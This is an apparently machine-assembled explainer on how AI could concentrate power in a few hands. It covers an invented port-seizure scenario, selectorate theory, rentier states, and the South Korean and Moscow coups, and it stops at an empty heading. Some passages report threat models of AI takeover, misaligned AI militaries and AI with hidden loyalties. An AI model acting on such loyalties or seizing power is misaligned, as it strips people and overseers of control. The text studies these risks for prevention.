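# How AI could concentrate control of communications, money and military force in a few hands

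## The scenario and its terms

Power concentration through artificial intelligence is a possible future in which a very small group of people, served by AI systems, makes the main decisions for everyone else. Presidents, chief executives and generals have always needed many other people to carry out their decisions, and those people could stall, talk to a newspaper or refuse. AI systems may come to carry out those decisions instead. A *controlling group*, meaning the small set of people whose decisions direct critical communications, large sums of money or armed force, would then need far less cooperation from staff, soldiers, workers and taxpayers. Few people study the problem full time, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, knew of only a few dozen working on it at all.

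### One day

Suppose seven people, some in government and some in business, want control of a port whose operator has turned them down. This one-day scenario is invented and simplified, but each step has a familiar present-day version.

The seven begin by agreeing on a course of action over a private network. Today they would do the talking themselves, but they would rely on aides to write the options paper, lawyers to mark the illegal options, and technicians to keep the network running. An *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps, could write the paper, estimate how neighbouring governments will react and record the decision. The discussion itself requires no technology newer than the telephone. The foreign-policy writer David Rothkopf (2008), in *They're Global Citizens. They're Hugely Rich. And They Pull the Strings*, reported that during that year's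 financial crisis the president of the New York Federal Reserve Bank spoke to him of regulators' "convening power", their ability to get the heads of the biggest financial firms into a room or onto a conference call.

Next the group pays the port's largest creditor so that it can call in the debt. At present a treasury employee enters the transfer, a colleague countersigns it, and compliance staff at the bank check the recipient. Any of them can delay it for a day, which is sometimes long enough to disrupt the plan. An AI agent with authority over the account would enter, check and release the transfer in seconds.

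At noon the public hears that the port is closing for safety reasons. Today, press officers would write that announcement, editors would decide whether to run it, and a reporter would probably call the harbour master to check it. An AI system could write a version for each of forty audiences, publish them on channels that members of the group own, and answer the replies. If it also ranked what people see on those channels, almost nobody might see the harbour master's denial.

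In the afternoon a military unit moves to the gates. Today, the order would pass from a minister through a general staff to a commander. Planners would work out routes and fuel, a legal officer would read the order, and a few hundred soldiers would climb into trucks or refuse. In the automated version, a planning system turns the order into routes and timings, and uncrewed vehicles drive to the gates.

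Some of these steps are closer to reality than others. Software already moves money with little human attention, while an uncrewed force that can hold a port gate through a confused afternoon is much harder to build. The general point doesn't depend on the port, though. Dean Ball of OpenAI, in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), observes that the state's monopoly on force has always consisted of soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy, all paid for by taxes on people's wages and production. He thinks autonomous machines could replace the soldiers and police, software could replace much of the bureaucracy, and revenue from data centres could replace the taxes on human work. Other large undertakings have also needed many people. 80,000 Hours puts the workforce of the Manhattan Project at 130,000 at its peak and that of Amazon at 1.5 million, and every one of those people had to find the work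 at least acceptable.

### Two readings of "AI in charge"

In the scenario, *AI in charge* means that AI systems carry out, and increasingly make, the decisions that staff, officials and soldiers used to handle. This definition leaves open who directs the AI, and people who use the phrase often assume different answers.

On one reading, the seven wanted the port and the AI got it for them. People give the orders, and machines carry them out in place of staff. On the other reading, the AI wrote the options, predicted the consequences and selected the reports that the seven read before they agreed. They are its superiors only in name, because although they could have refused, they had little independent information on which to base a refusal.

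In a fictional timeline by 80,000 Hours, the US government puts AI development under a council of officials and company executives. By 2035, two companies' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members. These systems are carrying out orders from their companies' executives, but to the rest of the council they are making the decisions.

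Leaders sometimes held command in name only even before computers existed. In *The Power Elite*, the American sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) wrote of the most powerful people in the country that advisers and consultants are often "the captains of their higher thought and decision". AI advisers would probably differ from human ones in their lack of variety. Human advisers disagree, compete for influence over the leader and sometimes leak information. One AI model could advise everybody at once, and a second opinion from another copy of it would add little.

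People began arguing publicly over the second reading in late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* describes a debate over "Handoverism", about how people who build very powerful AI would avoid handing power over to it, and whether they should build it if they can't. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Axios reported from unnamed sources that executives elsewhere were pushing back against a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said his essays constantly argue for legitimate democratic control. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

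Most writing on power concentration concerns the first reading, in which people give the orders. Even then, the AI may not follow the official chain of command. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers both AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader and AI with hidden loyalties.

### Two neighbouring risks

In an *AI takeover*, power passes to the AI systems themselves. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026) warns that a swarm of AI models outside anyone's control could try to overthrow a government, possibly as early as 2027. The port scenario is different because a person gave the order.

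In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) imagines militaries that depend wholly on AI. If the AI systems were *misaligned*, meaning that they pursued goals their makers did not intend, those running the American and Chinese forces might cooperate against both governments. She argues that the situation would be extremely precarious even without misalignment, because the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power.

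*Gradual disempowerment* is a slower process in which humans lose influence as AI does more of the work, without anyone having to seize power. 80,000 Hours says it overlaps heavily with power concentration but differs in two ways. Gradual disempowerment can end with no human holding power, whereas concentration always leaves some humans in power. Concentration also includes sudden, deliberate seizures.

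There is overlap, though. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, described a borderline case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. There is no coup and hardly a moment at which anyone could object. It still counts as concentration because a handful of people make the decisions.

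In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar lists two complaints she has heard about drawing these distinctions. The first is that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI seeking power, so the cases would be hard to tell apart at the time. The second is that it may hardly matter who wins, since most of the value of the future is lost either way. The first complaint seems right about what people would see. The second is a judgement about outcomes, and someone could accept it and still need the distinction because the remedies differ. If engineers learned to make AI reliably do what its operators want, that would remove most of the risk of AI takeover but leave the risk of humans concentrating power unchanged. It could even make concentration more likely by removing the fear that the AI might turn on its user, which 80,000 Hours lists among the reasons a would-be ruler might hold back.

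### Power, and the few who hold it

*Power* here means the ability to get one's way against resistance. Mills used nearly the same words, and *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, takes its definition from the sociologist Max Weber. Resistance can come from subordinates as well as rivals. A treasury clerk who delays a transfer is resisting, and replacing the clerk with software gives more power to whoever ordered the transfer, even if no law or title changes.

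The sociologist Michael Mann sorts power by where it comes from:

- Ideological power comes from influence over what people believe and value.
- Economic power comes from control over production and money.
- Military power comes from organised force.
- Political power comes from running a state.

People who hold one kind of power can often use it to gain another. A rich man can fund a candidate, and a general can make himself president. But the four kinds stay surprisingly separate, and a preacher with ten million followers can't order soldiers to move. The invented day involves all four. The announcement uses ideological power, the payment uses economic power, the unit at the gates uses military power, and the members in office use political power. Mills included only the economic, political and military domains, and thought that churches, schools and families had become subordinate to them.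 Mann's fourth category, ideological power, is useful here because control of communications matters so much to this subject.

*Extreme power concentration* means that a very small group decides the main questions for everyone else and nobody can check or remove that group. Stead and Hobbs divide a similar definition into three conditions. AI has to enable a person or group to acquire power, they have to use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result has to become so entrenched that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it. A dictatorship that could soon fall to a coup doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a monopoly that a court could break up.

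How many people are "the few"? The published counts run from six to about 6,000, mostly because the people counting are measuring different things.

Mills defined the power elite by the positions people hold in one country, the United States. It consists of political, economic and military circles that, as overlapping cliques, "share decisions having at least national consequences". He acknowledged that its size depends on where one draws the line, ranging from a very small circle if the line is high to no elite at all if it is low. He argued that the hundred most powerful Americans would be powerless without their posts. Members of these circles meet on company boards and in clubs, and many had similar schooling, but Mills did not think they were carrying out a joint plan. He thought they were frequently in some tension and came together only on certain points and in crises. Some of his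 account is now dated. *The Power Elite at 50* (Dandaneau, 2006) reports political scientist Alan Wolfe's view that global capitalism needs national elites less than it did, and that the military has lost weight in the American economy.

Rothkopf's "superclass" is everyone who can regularly affect millions of lives in more than one country, roughly 6,000 people, or about one in a million of those then alive. It includes heads of state, bankers, generals, media owners, religious leaders and the heads of terrorist organisations, and many of its members control nothing that would help to seize a port.

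In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) uses the smallest of the three main numbers, asking whether fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The question assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

Other definitions give different totals. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris's remark about AI that "basically six people" are determining the future for eight billion. A Bengali column in Prothom Alo, *অলিগার্কিদের বিশ্ব আর কতদিন টিকবে?* (roughly, "How much longer will the oligarchs' world last?"), uses a definition by which 59 serving heads of state or government are oligarchs, each of whom has at least $20 million and combines wealth with power.

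These figures show how much would have to happen for power to narrow from 6,000 people to fewer than 25, but they don't describe a trend. Automating the staff of 6,000 powerful people would not reduce their number, and many of them are rivals with money, lawyers and in some cases armies. For the number to fall below 25, nearly all of them would also have to lose their power, and 80,000 Hours lists their interest in keeping it as one reason for optimism.

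### How dispersed power still is

Wealth and power are unequally distributed today, but they are far from being concentrated in 25 people. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, whose figures date from about 2025, over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion live in electoral democracies, and global income inequality is falling. No country earned more than a quarter of the world's GDP. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, took in $680 billion, equal to about 0.6 percent of the world's $110 trillion GDP. Even that overstates Walmart's share, because its revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from others, while GDP counts the value of those goods only once.

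Two of these figures have since changed. The United States now accounts for about 26 percent of world GDP, slightly above the threshold. The wealth of the richest people has changed much more. The profile put the combined wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion, while Mother Jones' *Number go up* (2026) puts Elon Musk's alone at $830 billion. According to The Insider's *The rich get richer*, the dozen richest Americans hold more than $2 trillion, about four times their total in 2020. Falling global income inequality is compatible with rapidly growing fortunes at the very top, since one concerns the incomes of the whole population and the other the wealth of a few people. Much of the new wealth comes from higher share prices. This wealth buys influence but doesn't by itself give anyone command of a police force.

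Measuring each country's or company's share of power separately can make power look more dispersed than it is if the largest ones act together. According to Rothkopf's figures, the top 50 financial institutions controlled nearly a third of the world's assets in 2008, by one measure.

AI is more concentrated than the economy around it. Only a few companies, called *frontier AI companies*, develop the most capable general AI models of their time. In June 2026 Cotra judged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be within a few months of one another in capability. In late November thezvi was catching up on new models from OpenAI (Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2) and on Google's well-received Gemini Neon. Gupta, reporting for LiveMint in February, also included xAI and a few Chinese companies in the leading group. The report quoted Amodei as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that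 had happened "almost by accident".

Even fewer companies control the hardware that AI runs on. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. For now, the frontier AI companies limit one another's power, because a customer or government that one of them refuses can go to another. That would change if one company automated its own AI research first and got far ahead of the others, which 80,000 Hours considers possible but far from certain.

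## Why rulers have needed many people to cooperate

Rulers need enough supporters to hold off rivals, and many more people to collect taxes, staff offices, guard buildings and fight. A general can be needed for both support and work, while a tax clerk is normally needed only for work. AI could reduce both needs, but scholars have mostly studied them separately, and the evidence about them differs.

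### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, presents the best-known formal theory of political support. An earlier version of the model, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), describes democracies, monarchies and dictatorships by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate*, of size S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and W depends on the electoral rules. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members, and the winning coalition a few powerful officials.

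The leader has a budget, R. She can spend it on public goods, such as the rule of law or national defence, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as monopolies, padded contracts and bribes, which go only to people she picks. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend.

Most policies mix benefits for everyone with benefits for chosen supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite Robert Bates's work on African governments that bought crops through state boards, usually below the world price. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but low prices combined with cheap loans, fertiliser and seed let officials choose which farmers to help.

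Suppose a leader has a budget of 100. She can spend it all on a public project worth 2 to each person in the country, or divide it among the W supporters she needs to stay in office, who then get 100/W each. Her supporters prefer the project if 100/W is less than 2, which is true when W is more than 50. If she needs 1,000 supporters, she could pay them only 0.10 each, so she builds the project. If AI cuts the number she needs to 10, while her budget and her wish to stay in office remain the same, she can pay them 10 each, five times what the project is worth to them, and she drops it. In a country of a million people, the public then loses benefits worth two million so that her supporters can share 100.

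King Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional monarch at home, where he had to work with ministers and a parliament. In the Congo, which he also ruled in the late nineteenth century, he needed the support of little more than the Force Publique to hold power. This was the armed force that enforced the extraction of the territory's wealth.

The theory also explains why supporters of a leader with a small coalition tend to be loyal. A rival can promise them more, but once in office he will choose his lasting coalition from the whole selectorate. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in it is only W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. The smaller that fraction, the more the rival has to offer up front.

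A stripped-down version of the model, with private payments only, shows how much this saves the leader. Let g be what she pays each supporter in every round, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value of a payment in the next round relative to the same payment now. A loyal supporter expects a stream of payments worth g/(1−δ). The rival can offer at most R/W immediately, followed by a W/S chance of receiving g in each later round. The leader is safe if

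g/(1−δ) ≥ R/W + (W/S) × δg/(1−δ).

Rearranging gives her minimum total payment to the coalition, W × g, as R(1−δ)/(1−δW/S). Suppose the budget R is 100, δ is 0.9 and the coalition W has 10 members. If they come from a selectorate S of 1,000, she can secure their support for about 10 in total and keep the other 90. If only 12 people are eligible, she must pay 40, because a defector would very probably also find a place under the new leader.

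The bargaining power of a ruler's supporters depends on how many people could replace them. A ruler who needs the support of any ten officers out of a thousand can offer them little, because others could take their places. If the ruler instead needs ten of the only twelve engineers able to run the country's military AI, those ten could bargain hard, and they would gain some of the power lost by the 990 other supporters the ruler no longer needed. Davidson and colleagues think that a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI could eventually replace even his closest allies, leaving almost nobody to bargain with.

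Applying the theory to AI is complicated because W, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, depends on a country's rules for removing a leader, and software doesn't change the number of votes an elected president needs. AI could reduce W from 1,000 to 10 only if the other 990 people mattered because of the soldiers, money or staff they brought. For example, a ruler needs the support of a general whose troops are loyal to him, but not if those troops are replaced by machines that take orders directly from the ruler. In a working democracy, AI would have to help the leader abolish elections or make them ineffective before W could fall.

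### How good the evidence on coalition size is

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tested the theory on data from many countries, but two political scientists found a serious error in its method. Countries with large winning coalitions (W) are mostly democracies, and the correlation between W and democracy scores is about 0.8. An apparent benefit of a large W might therefore come from something else about democracy, such as political attitudes. The usual remedy is to include each country's democracy score in the regression alongside W. The book instead included only the part of that score that W and the size of the selectorate (S) could not predict. This credited W with all the variation it shares with democracy, so the estimated effect of W was the same as if democracy had been left out.

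Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, put the actual scores back in and found that 33 of the book's 70 reported coefficients either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. Under the theory, government spending should rise with W, but the estimate went from 2.32 to −4.47. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added almost 13.5 years to life expectancy compared with the smallest, and Clarke and Stone found this more than four times too large.

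Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* and ran new tests without the faulty technique. W, the size of the winning coalition, had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. Two of the same researchers, with Melnick, later found in *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) that leaders provide less to the public and relatively more in private rewards the longer they stay in power, but that coalition size matters more than time in office.

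The association between large coalitions and public goods has probably survived testing, though the most favourable tests come from the researchers who proposed the theory. The claim about loyalty has weaker support. The original data allowed only five possible values for W and three for S, and W and W/S were almost perfectly correlated, so those tests could hardly separate the effect of a small coalition from that of a small ratio. None of these datasets includes a country run by a ruler with ten supporters and a workforce of machines. The arithmetic gives reason to expect a ruler's incentives to worsen as W falls, but nobody knows by how much.

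### Armies, taxes and oil

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need their labour, taxes and military service. People who supply these can ask for something in return. The paper cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought this reliance did much to make governments more inclusive.

Rulers depend most directly on the cooperation of their soldiers. A state that wants a motivated army drawn from the general population has a reason to educate its people and give them political rights. The government also can't harm its soldiers' families too much, because the soldiers could overthrow it or stand aside while others did.

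Rulers have often raised mass armies from people who had little political say. The Soviet Union conscripted millions who could not vote their rulers out. Nineteenth-century Prussia had conscription but weighted votes by taxes paid, so a poor conscript had much less say than a rich taxpayer. A government that needs soldiers has a reason to make concessions, but it can also have a reason to use propaganda and harsher discipline. Its need for soldiers gives people a chance to bargain, and whether they gain anything depends on whether they can organise.

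People can quietly resist taxation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even basic tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance, because no state can watch every taxpayer. A modern government also gets more revenue from skilled and productive people, which gives it a reason to pay for schools. They say this need for an educated population helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. But many authoritarian governments also tax their people effectively, and even in South Korea and Taiwan democracy was slow to arrive.

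States funded mainly by oil are the usual test of what happens when a government no longer needs taxpayers. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, because most of their revenue comes from a resource rather than from their citizens' work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that a leader who fears revolution can restrict freedom of assembly and information or appease people with more public goods, and that the choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. One plausible reason is that shutting down communications disrupts taxpayers' work but not oil production.

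Researchers dispute whether oil causes authoritarian rule. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that most studies compared oil states with other states, which differ in many ways besides oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals was not associated with a shift towards authoritarianism. If they are right, many oil states are autocracies for reasons that predate the oil. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is one, which suggests that a new source of revenue does less damage where elections and courts already work. Norway is an imperfect guide to the future, though, because its government still depends on Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

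### AI revenue in place of taxes on labour

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could turn ordinary economies into something like rentier states. They note that about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that most governments rely heavily on their citizens for revenue. If AI systems did most of the work, their profits would become the main source of tax revenue. A government would then lose less by neglecting its citizens' schooling or rolling back their civil liberties, because little of its income would depend on its citizens. The researchers argue from earlier research and don't measure the effect themselves.

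Automation could at first leave a government short of money and weaker than before. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, cites research in which government revenue falls as automation increases, because taxes on labour are the largest source of it. AI companies are also hard to tax because they operate across borders and can move ownership of their software to low-tax countries. A ruler could stop depending on workers' taxes only by finding a way to collect from whoever owns the AI. If the owners are a handful of companies, the ruler would then depend on a few people who could threaten to stop paying.

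A further objection, based on selectorate theory, is that an elected leader needs a large coalition as long as votes count, wherever the state's revenue comes from. Public goods should therefore remain the cheapest way for her to keep her job. Voters could tax the AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such redistribution might leave people materially well off, but they expect elections to become a formality as the state stops needing voters for anything else.

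AI's effect on elections largely depends on what keeps elections in place. In the selectorate model, leaders do better when they need fewer supporters to stay in power, so an incumbent always has some reason to reduce that number. AI revenue changes little if laws and habits stop her, but AI could remove the obstacle if she is held back by the prospect of strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse orders. Historical evidence on taxes and oil can't settle this, because in every case the ruler still needed people to enforce their rule.

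### South Korea, 3 December 2024

A recent attempt to seize power in South Korea, a rich democracy, shows what those enforcers can do in a single night. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative facing an opposition-controlled legislature, declared martial law at 10:29 pm, according to Kwak (2025) in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this kind of attempt a *self-coup*, in which a leader already in office illegally paralyses other state institutions to consolidate or prolong his power.

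The Constitutional Court's judgment removing Yoon from office, translated in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, describes the orders in detail. Yoon told his defence minister to send troops to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional right to demand an end to martial law. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Because too few members had yet gathered for a valid vote, Yoon told the army's special forces, among others, to force the door and drag out the people inside. He called the national police commissioner six times, and the commissioner ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. The defence minister had the military's counterintelligence commander look for leading politicians so that troops could arrest them. Other troops entered the election commission, took the duty officers' phones and photographed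 its computer system.

Much of the hierarchy did as Yoon asked. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) lists five senior officers whom a court convicted of taking part, including the army chief of staff and the heads of the special warfare, capital defence and counterintelligence commands. The police chiefs cooperated too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) reports that the court found they let soldiers into the compound but kept lawmakers out.

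The decree still failed. Some lawmakers climbed over the fences, and ARY News' *Ex-South Korea leader Yoon gets life in prison for insurrection* (2026) describes staff barricading doors with office furniture against armed troops. Enough lawmakers got inside to hold a vote, and they voted unanimously to lift martial law. The troops withdrew soon afterwards. The Japan News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Receives Life Sentence for Imposing Martial Law* (2026) reports that the decree lasted about six hours and that there were no casualties.

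The courts have since dealt with the attempt in several separate cases:

- In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office.
- In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and News' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the appeal ruling.
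- In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, which is final. Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) gives the grounds as denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying and then destroying the martial law proclamation, and using his security service to resist arrest.
- In September 2026 the five commanders received between nine and 18 years.
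- In November 2026 the Supreme Court called the declaration of martial law unconstitutional. In the same case, as WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports, it ruled 9–3 that prosecutors had not proved that the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, meant to help Yoon by calling a cabinet meeting.

Human reluctance mattered most at the chamber. Armed soldiers had reached the building, and their commanders had orders to remove the people inside, but the lawmakers stayed and voted. The Constitutional Court credited the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. Kwak, a former law professor, also lists the troops' hesitation among the causes of failure. Machines that obeyed every order might well have removed the lawmakers. It is less certain how much of the restraint came from the soldiers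 and police themselves, because the court that sentenced Yoon counted signs of restraint in the use of force in his favour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-President Yoon found guilty of leading insurrection, sentenced to life* (2026).

The withdrawal also depended on human commanders, who stopped once the Assembly had voted. An automated force might have stopped too, if its designers had made it put the legislature's vote above the president's orders. Autonomous weapons in general raise this problem of whose authority should prevail, and the South Korean case provides no evidence of how a real system would resolve it.

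It is harder to tell whether lawmakers got through the police blockade because people failed to cooperate. The police leadership complied, but individual officers may have been half-hearted, as the Constitutional Court's remark suggests. Alternatively, the large compound may have been hard to seal at short notice. Uncrewed patrols and cameras would help a future plotter with either problem.

Poor preparation had little to do with anyone's refusal. The sentencing court found that Yoon had no especially elaborate plan, and the police chiefs may have learned of the scheme only that day. A more competent human plotter, or one with good AI advice, could have done better. But plotters often have to tell few people in advance because any of them might talk, which makes coups partly a problem of coordination.

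Some of the resistance came from people Yoon never commanded. Citizens rushed to the Assembly, and lawmakers from more than one party voted against him. If machines had replaced every soldier, these people would still have been in the way, but the soldiers' unwillingness to hurt them would have been gone. A refusal stopped Yoon only when it came from someone whose work he needed for the next step. Within the government, Han and the relevant ministers did not sign the declaration of martial law, and Han testified that he had tried to talk Yoon out of it, but Yoon went ahead anyway.

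Yoon did find people willing to protect him personally. Weeks after his impeachment, members of the presidential security service resisted investigators who came to arrest him. They delayed his arrest but could not restore his control of the government.

The prison sentences may make South Korean officers more reluctant to take part in a future plot. The court that convicted the police chiefs held that people who learn of a plot only on the day can still be guilty if they understand its purpose and take part, so even an officer who gets an order at the last minute has to consider the risk of prison. That risk would not deter a machine, so the law could deter only the people who built it or gave it the order.

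## How small groups coordinate

Someone in a high post has people to command, but may not know what the holders of other high posts are about to do. A defence minister, a central banker and the owner of a satellite network could together halt most of a country's business. But if only one of them acts, the other two can let him fail. Before they can act as a controlling group, they have to agree on an aim, and each has to believe that the others will go through with it. Much of the best evidence on how people reach that point comes from military coups, in which officers have to pick a side within hours and can sometimes describe the decision to a researcher years later.

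### Joining the side that is going to win

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, wrote *Seizing Power* (2014) about why some coups succeed and others fail. As he explained in Good Authority, he spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analysed every attempt in the world from 1950 to 2000. He calls a coup a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, so each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. He rejects the ideas that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

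Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) reports that most of the officers Naunihal Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took in a coup. They wanted to be on the winning side, felt responsible for their soldiers, and feared starting a civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of an unresolved coup, haunts military officers. Some will back the side that seems to be winning even if they prefer the other.

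A game like this can settle in two opposite ways. Officers who dislike their president still expect their colleagues to arrest a rebel, so nobody rebels and the expectation proves correct. If they come to think the rest of the army has changed sides, they obey the new ruler for the same reason. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher describes a tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, although some have only been vague. When nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for consent. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if the rest preferred the old government, because they couldn't safely ask one another which side they supported.

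This also explains why plotters seize radio stations. According to Singh, they do better to announce that they have already won and that the important commanders are with them than to air their grievances. The announcement may become true if enough officers believe it.

### Success by rank

Singh counted 471 coup attempts, of which 238 succeeded, or about half. He found that coups led by generals succeeded most often, followed by those led by middle-ranking officers, and then those led by captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar gap in 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Coups led by officers who belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time (about 146 of 191 attempts), compared with 29 percent for those led by other officers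 (about 83 of 286).

These researchers sorted the plotters by political position, which can differ from military rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was only a colonel when he moved against General Naguib in Egypt in 1954, but they counted it as an elite coup because he already sat on the ruling military council.

Singh's explanation is that generals have the contacts and credibility to make a takeover look finished. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, objects that generals may just command more force, in which case the same figures would also fit the battle theory. He adds that Singh's statistical case relies only on the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues against the battle theory by claiming that plotters with the least firepower succeed most often.

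Capozza also argues that coup success rates are a poor measure of how strong governments are. Plotters wait to act until their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the rates reflect how much risk plotters accept. If he is right, AI that made coups easier might lead to more attempts, with about half still failing.

Few of these coups took place in countries like those where companies now develop the most advanced AI. Singh says coups are rare in wealthy, long-established democracies, and that researchers don't know which of several plausible reasons explains their rarity. His account of how officers decide may still apply in such countries, though the rates probably don't.

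### Moscow, August 1991

The failed Soviet coup of 1991 suggests that holding high posts is not enough to seize power. On 19 August, according to The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1991 a Coup Was Attempted in Moscow* (2019), Soviet television broadcast *Swan Lake* between announcements that a State Emergency Committee had taken over from a supposedly ill Mikhail Gorbachev. Vice President Gennady Yanayev headed the eight-member committee, which included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. On paper, they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* treats the case as a puzzle because the coup failed even with the top of the military behind it.

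The committee's main opponent was Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then the largest Soviet republic. He was in the Russian parliament building in Moscow with far fewer armed men. The committee closed most newspapers but never silenced its opponents. Two young radio stations kept broadcasting, partly from inside the parliament, and people with short-wave sets could listen to the BBC. The committee didn't fully control even central television. *How I Remember the Putsch* (The Moscow Times, 2011), a personal recollection, describes a young news anchor who noticed that the authorities weren't monitoring her and used the three o'clock bulletin to report what the resisters had been doing. So little other news was available that the whole country seemed to be watching.

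In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's side used this opening better than the plotters used their monopoly. It persuaded the public, the army and the politicians that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but the plotters became almost certain that their own troops would disobey. They therefore called off the assault on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

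Other explanations give more weight to the crowds around the building and to officers who really did refuse to help. These are hard to separate from Singh's explanation, because visible crowds and a few real refusals made Yeltsin's claims believable. Either way, the committee was unsure whether people would follow orders. Plotters with machine units would have less reason to worry that frightened conscripts wouldn't fire, but they would have to trust the software. An opponent might stop an assault in much the same way by convincing them that someone had tampered with it.

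Critics have found coups that fit Singh's theory less well. During the Turkish attempt of 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan was still free and reached the public through a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that capturing one station no longer creates the impression of victory, and that Singh was too quick to dismiss street protests. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh called Turkey a textbook failure to make a coup appear inevitable. His reading is reasonable, but the theory is hard to refute, because almost any failed coup can be described afterwards as one that did not look inevitable enough.

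Orbach also objects that beliefs matter more than Singh allows. When junior officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, part of the army leadership was sympathetic and some undecided officers were beginning to lean toward the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Officers regarded his authority as divine, and from then on no one of importance could support the rebels. The coordination theory can explain this case too, but only if officers' loyalties help determine what they expect of one another. South Korean officers in 2024 may similarly have read the legislature's unanimous vote as a public sign of which side other officers would take.

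### A game with ten units

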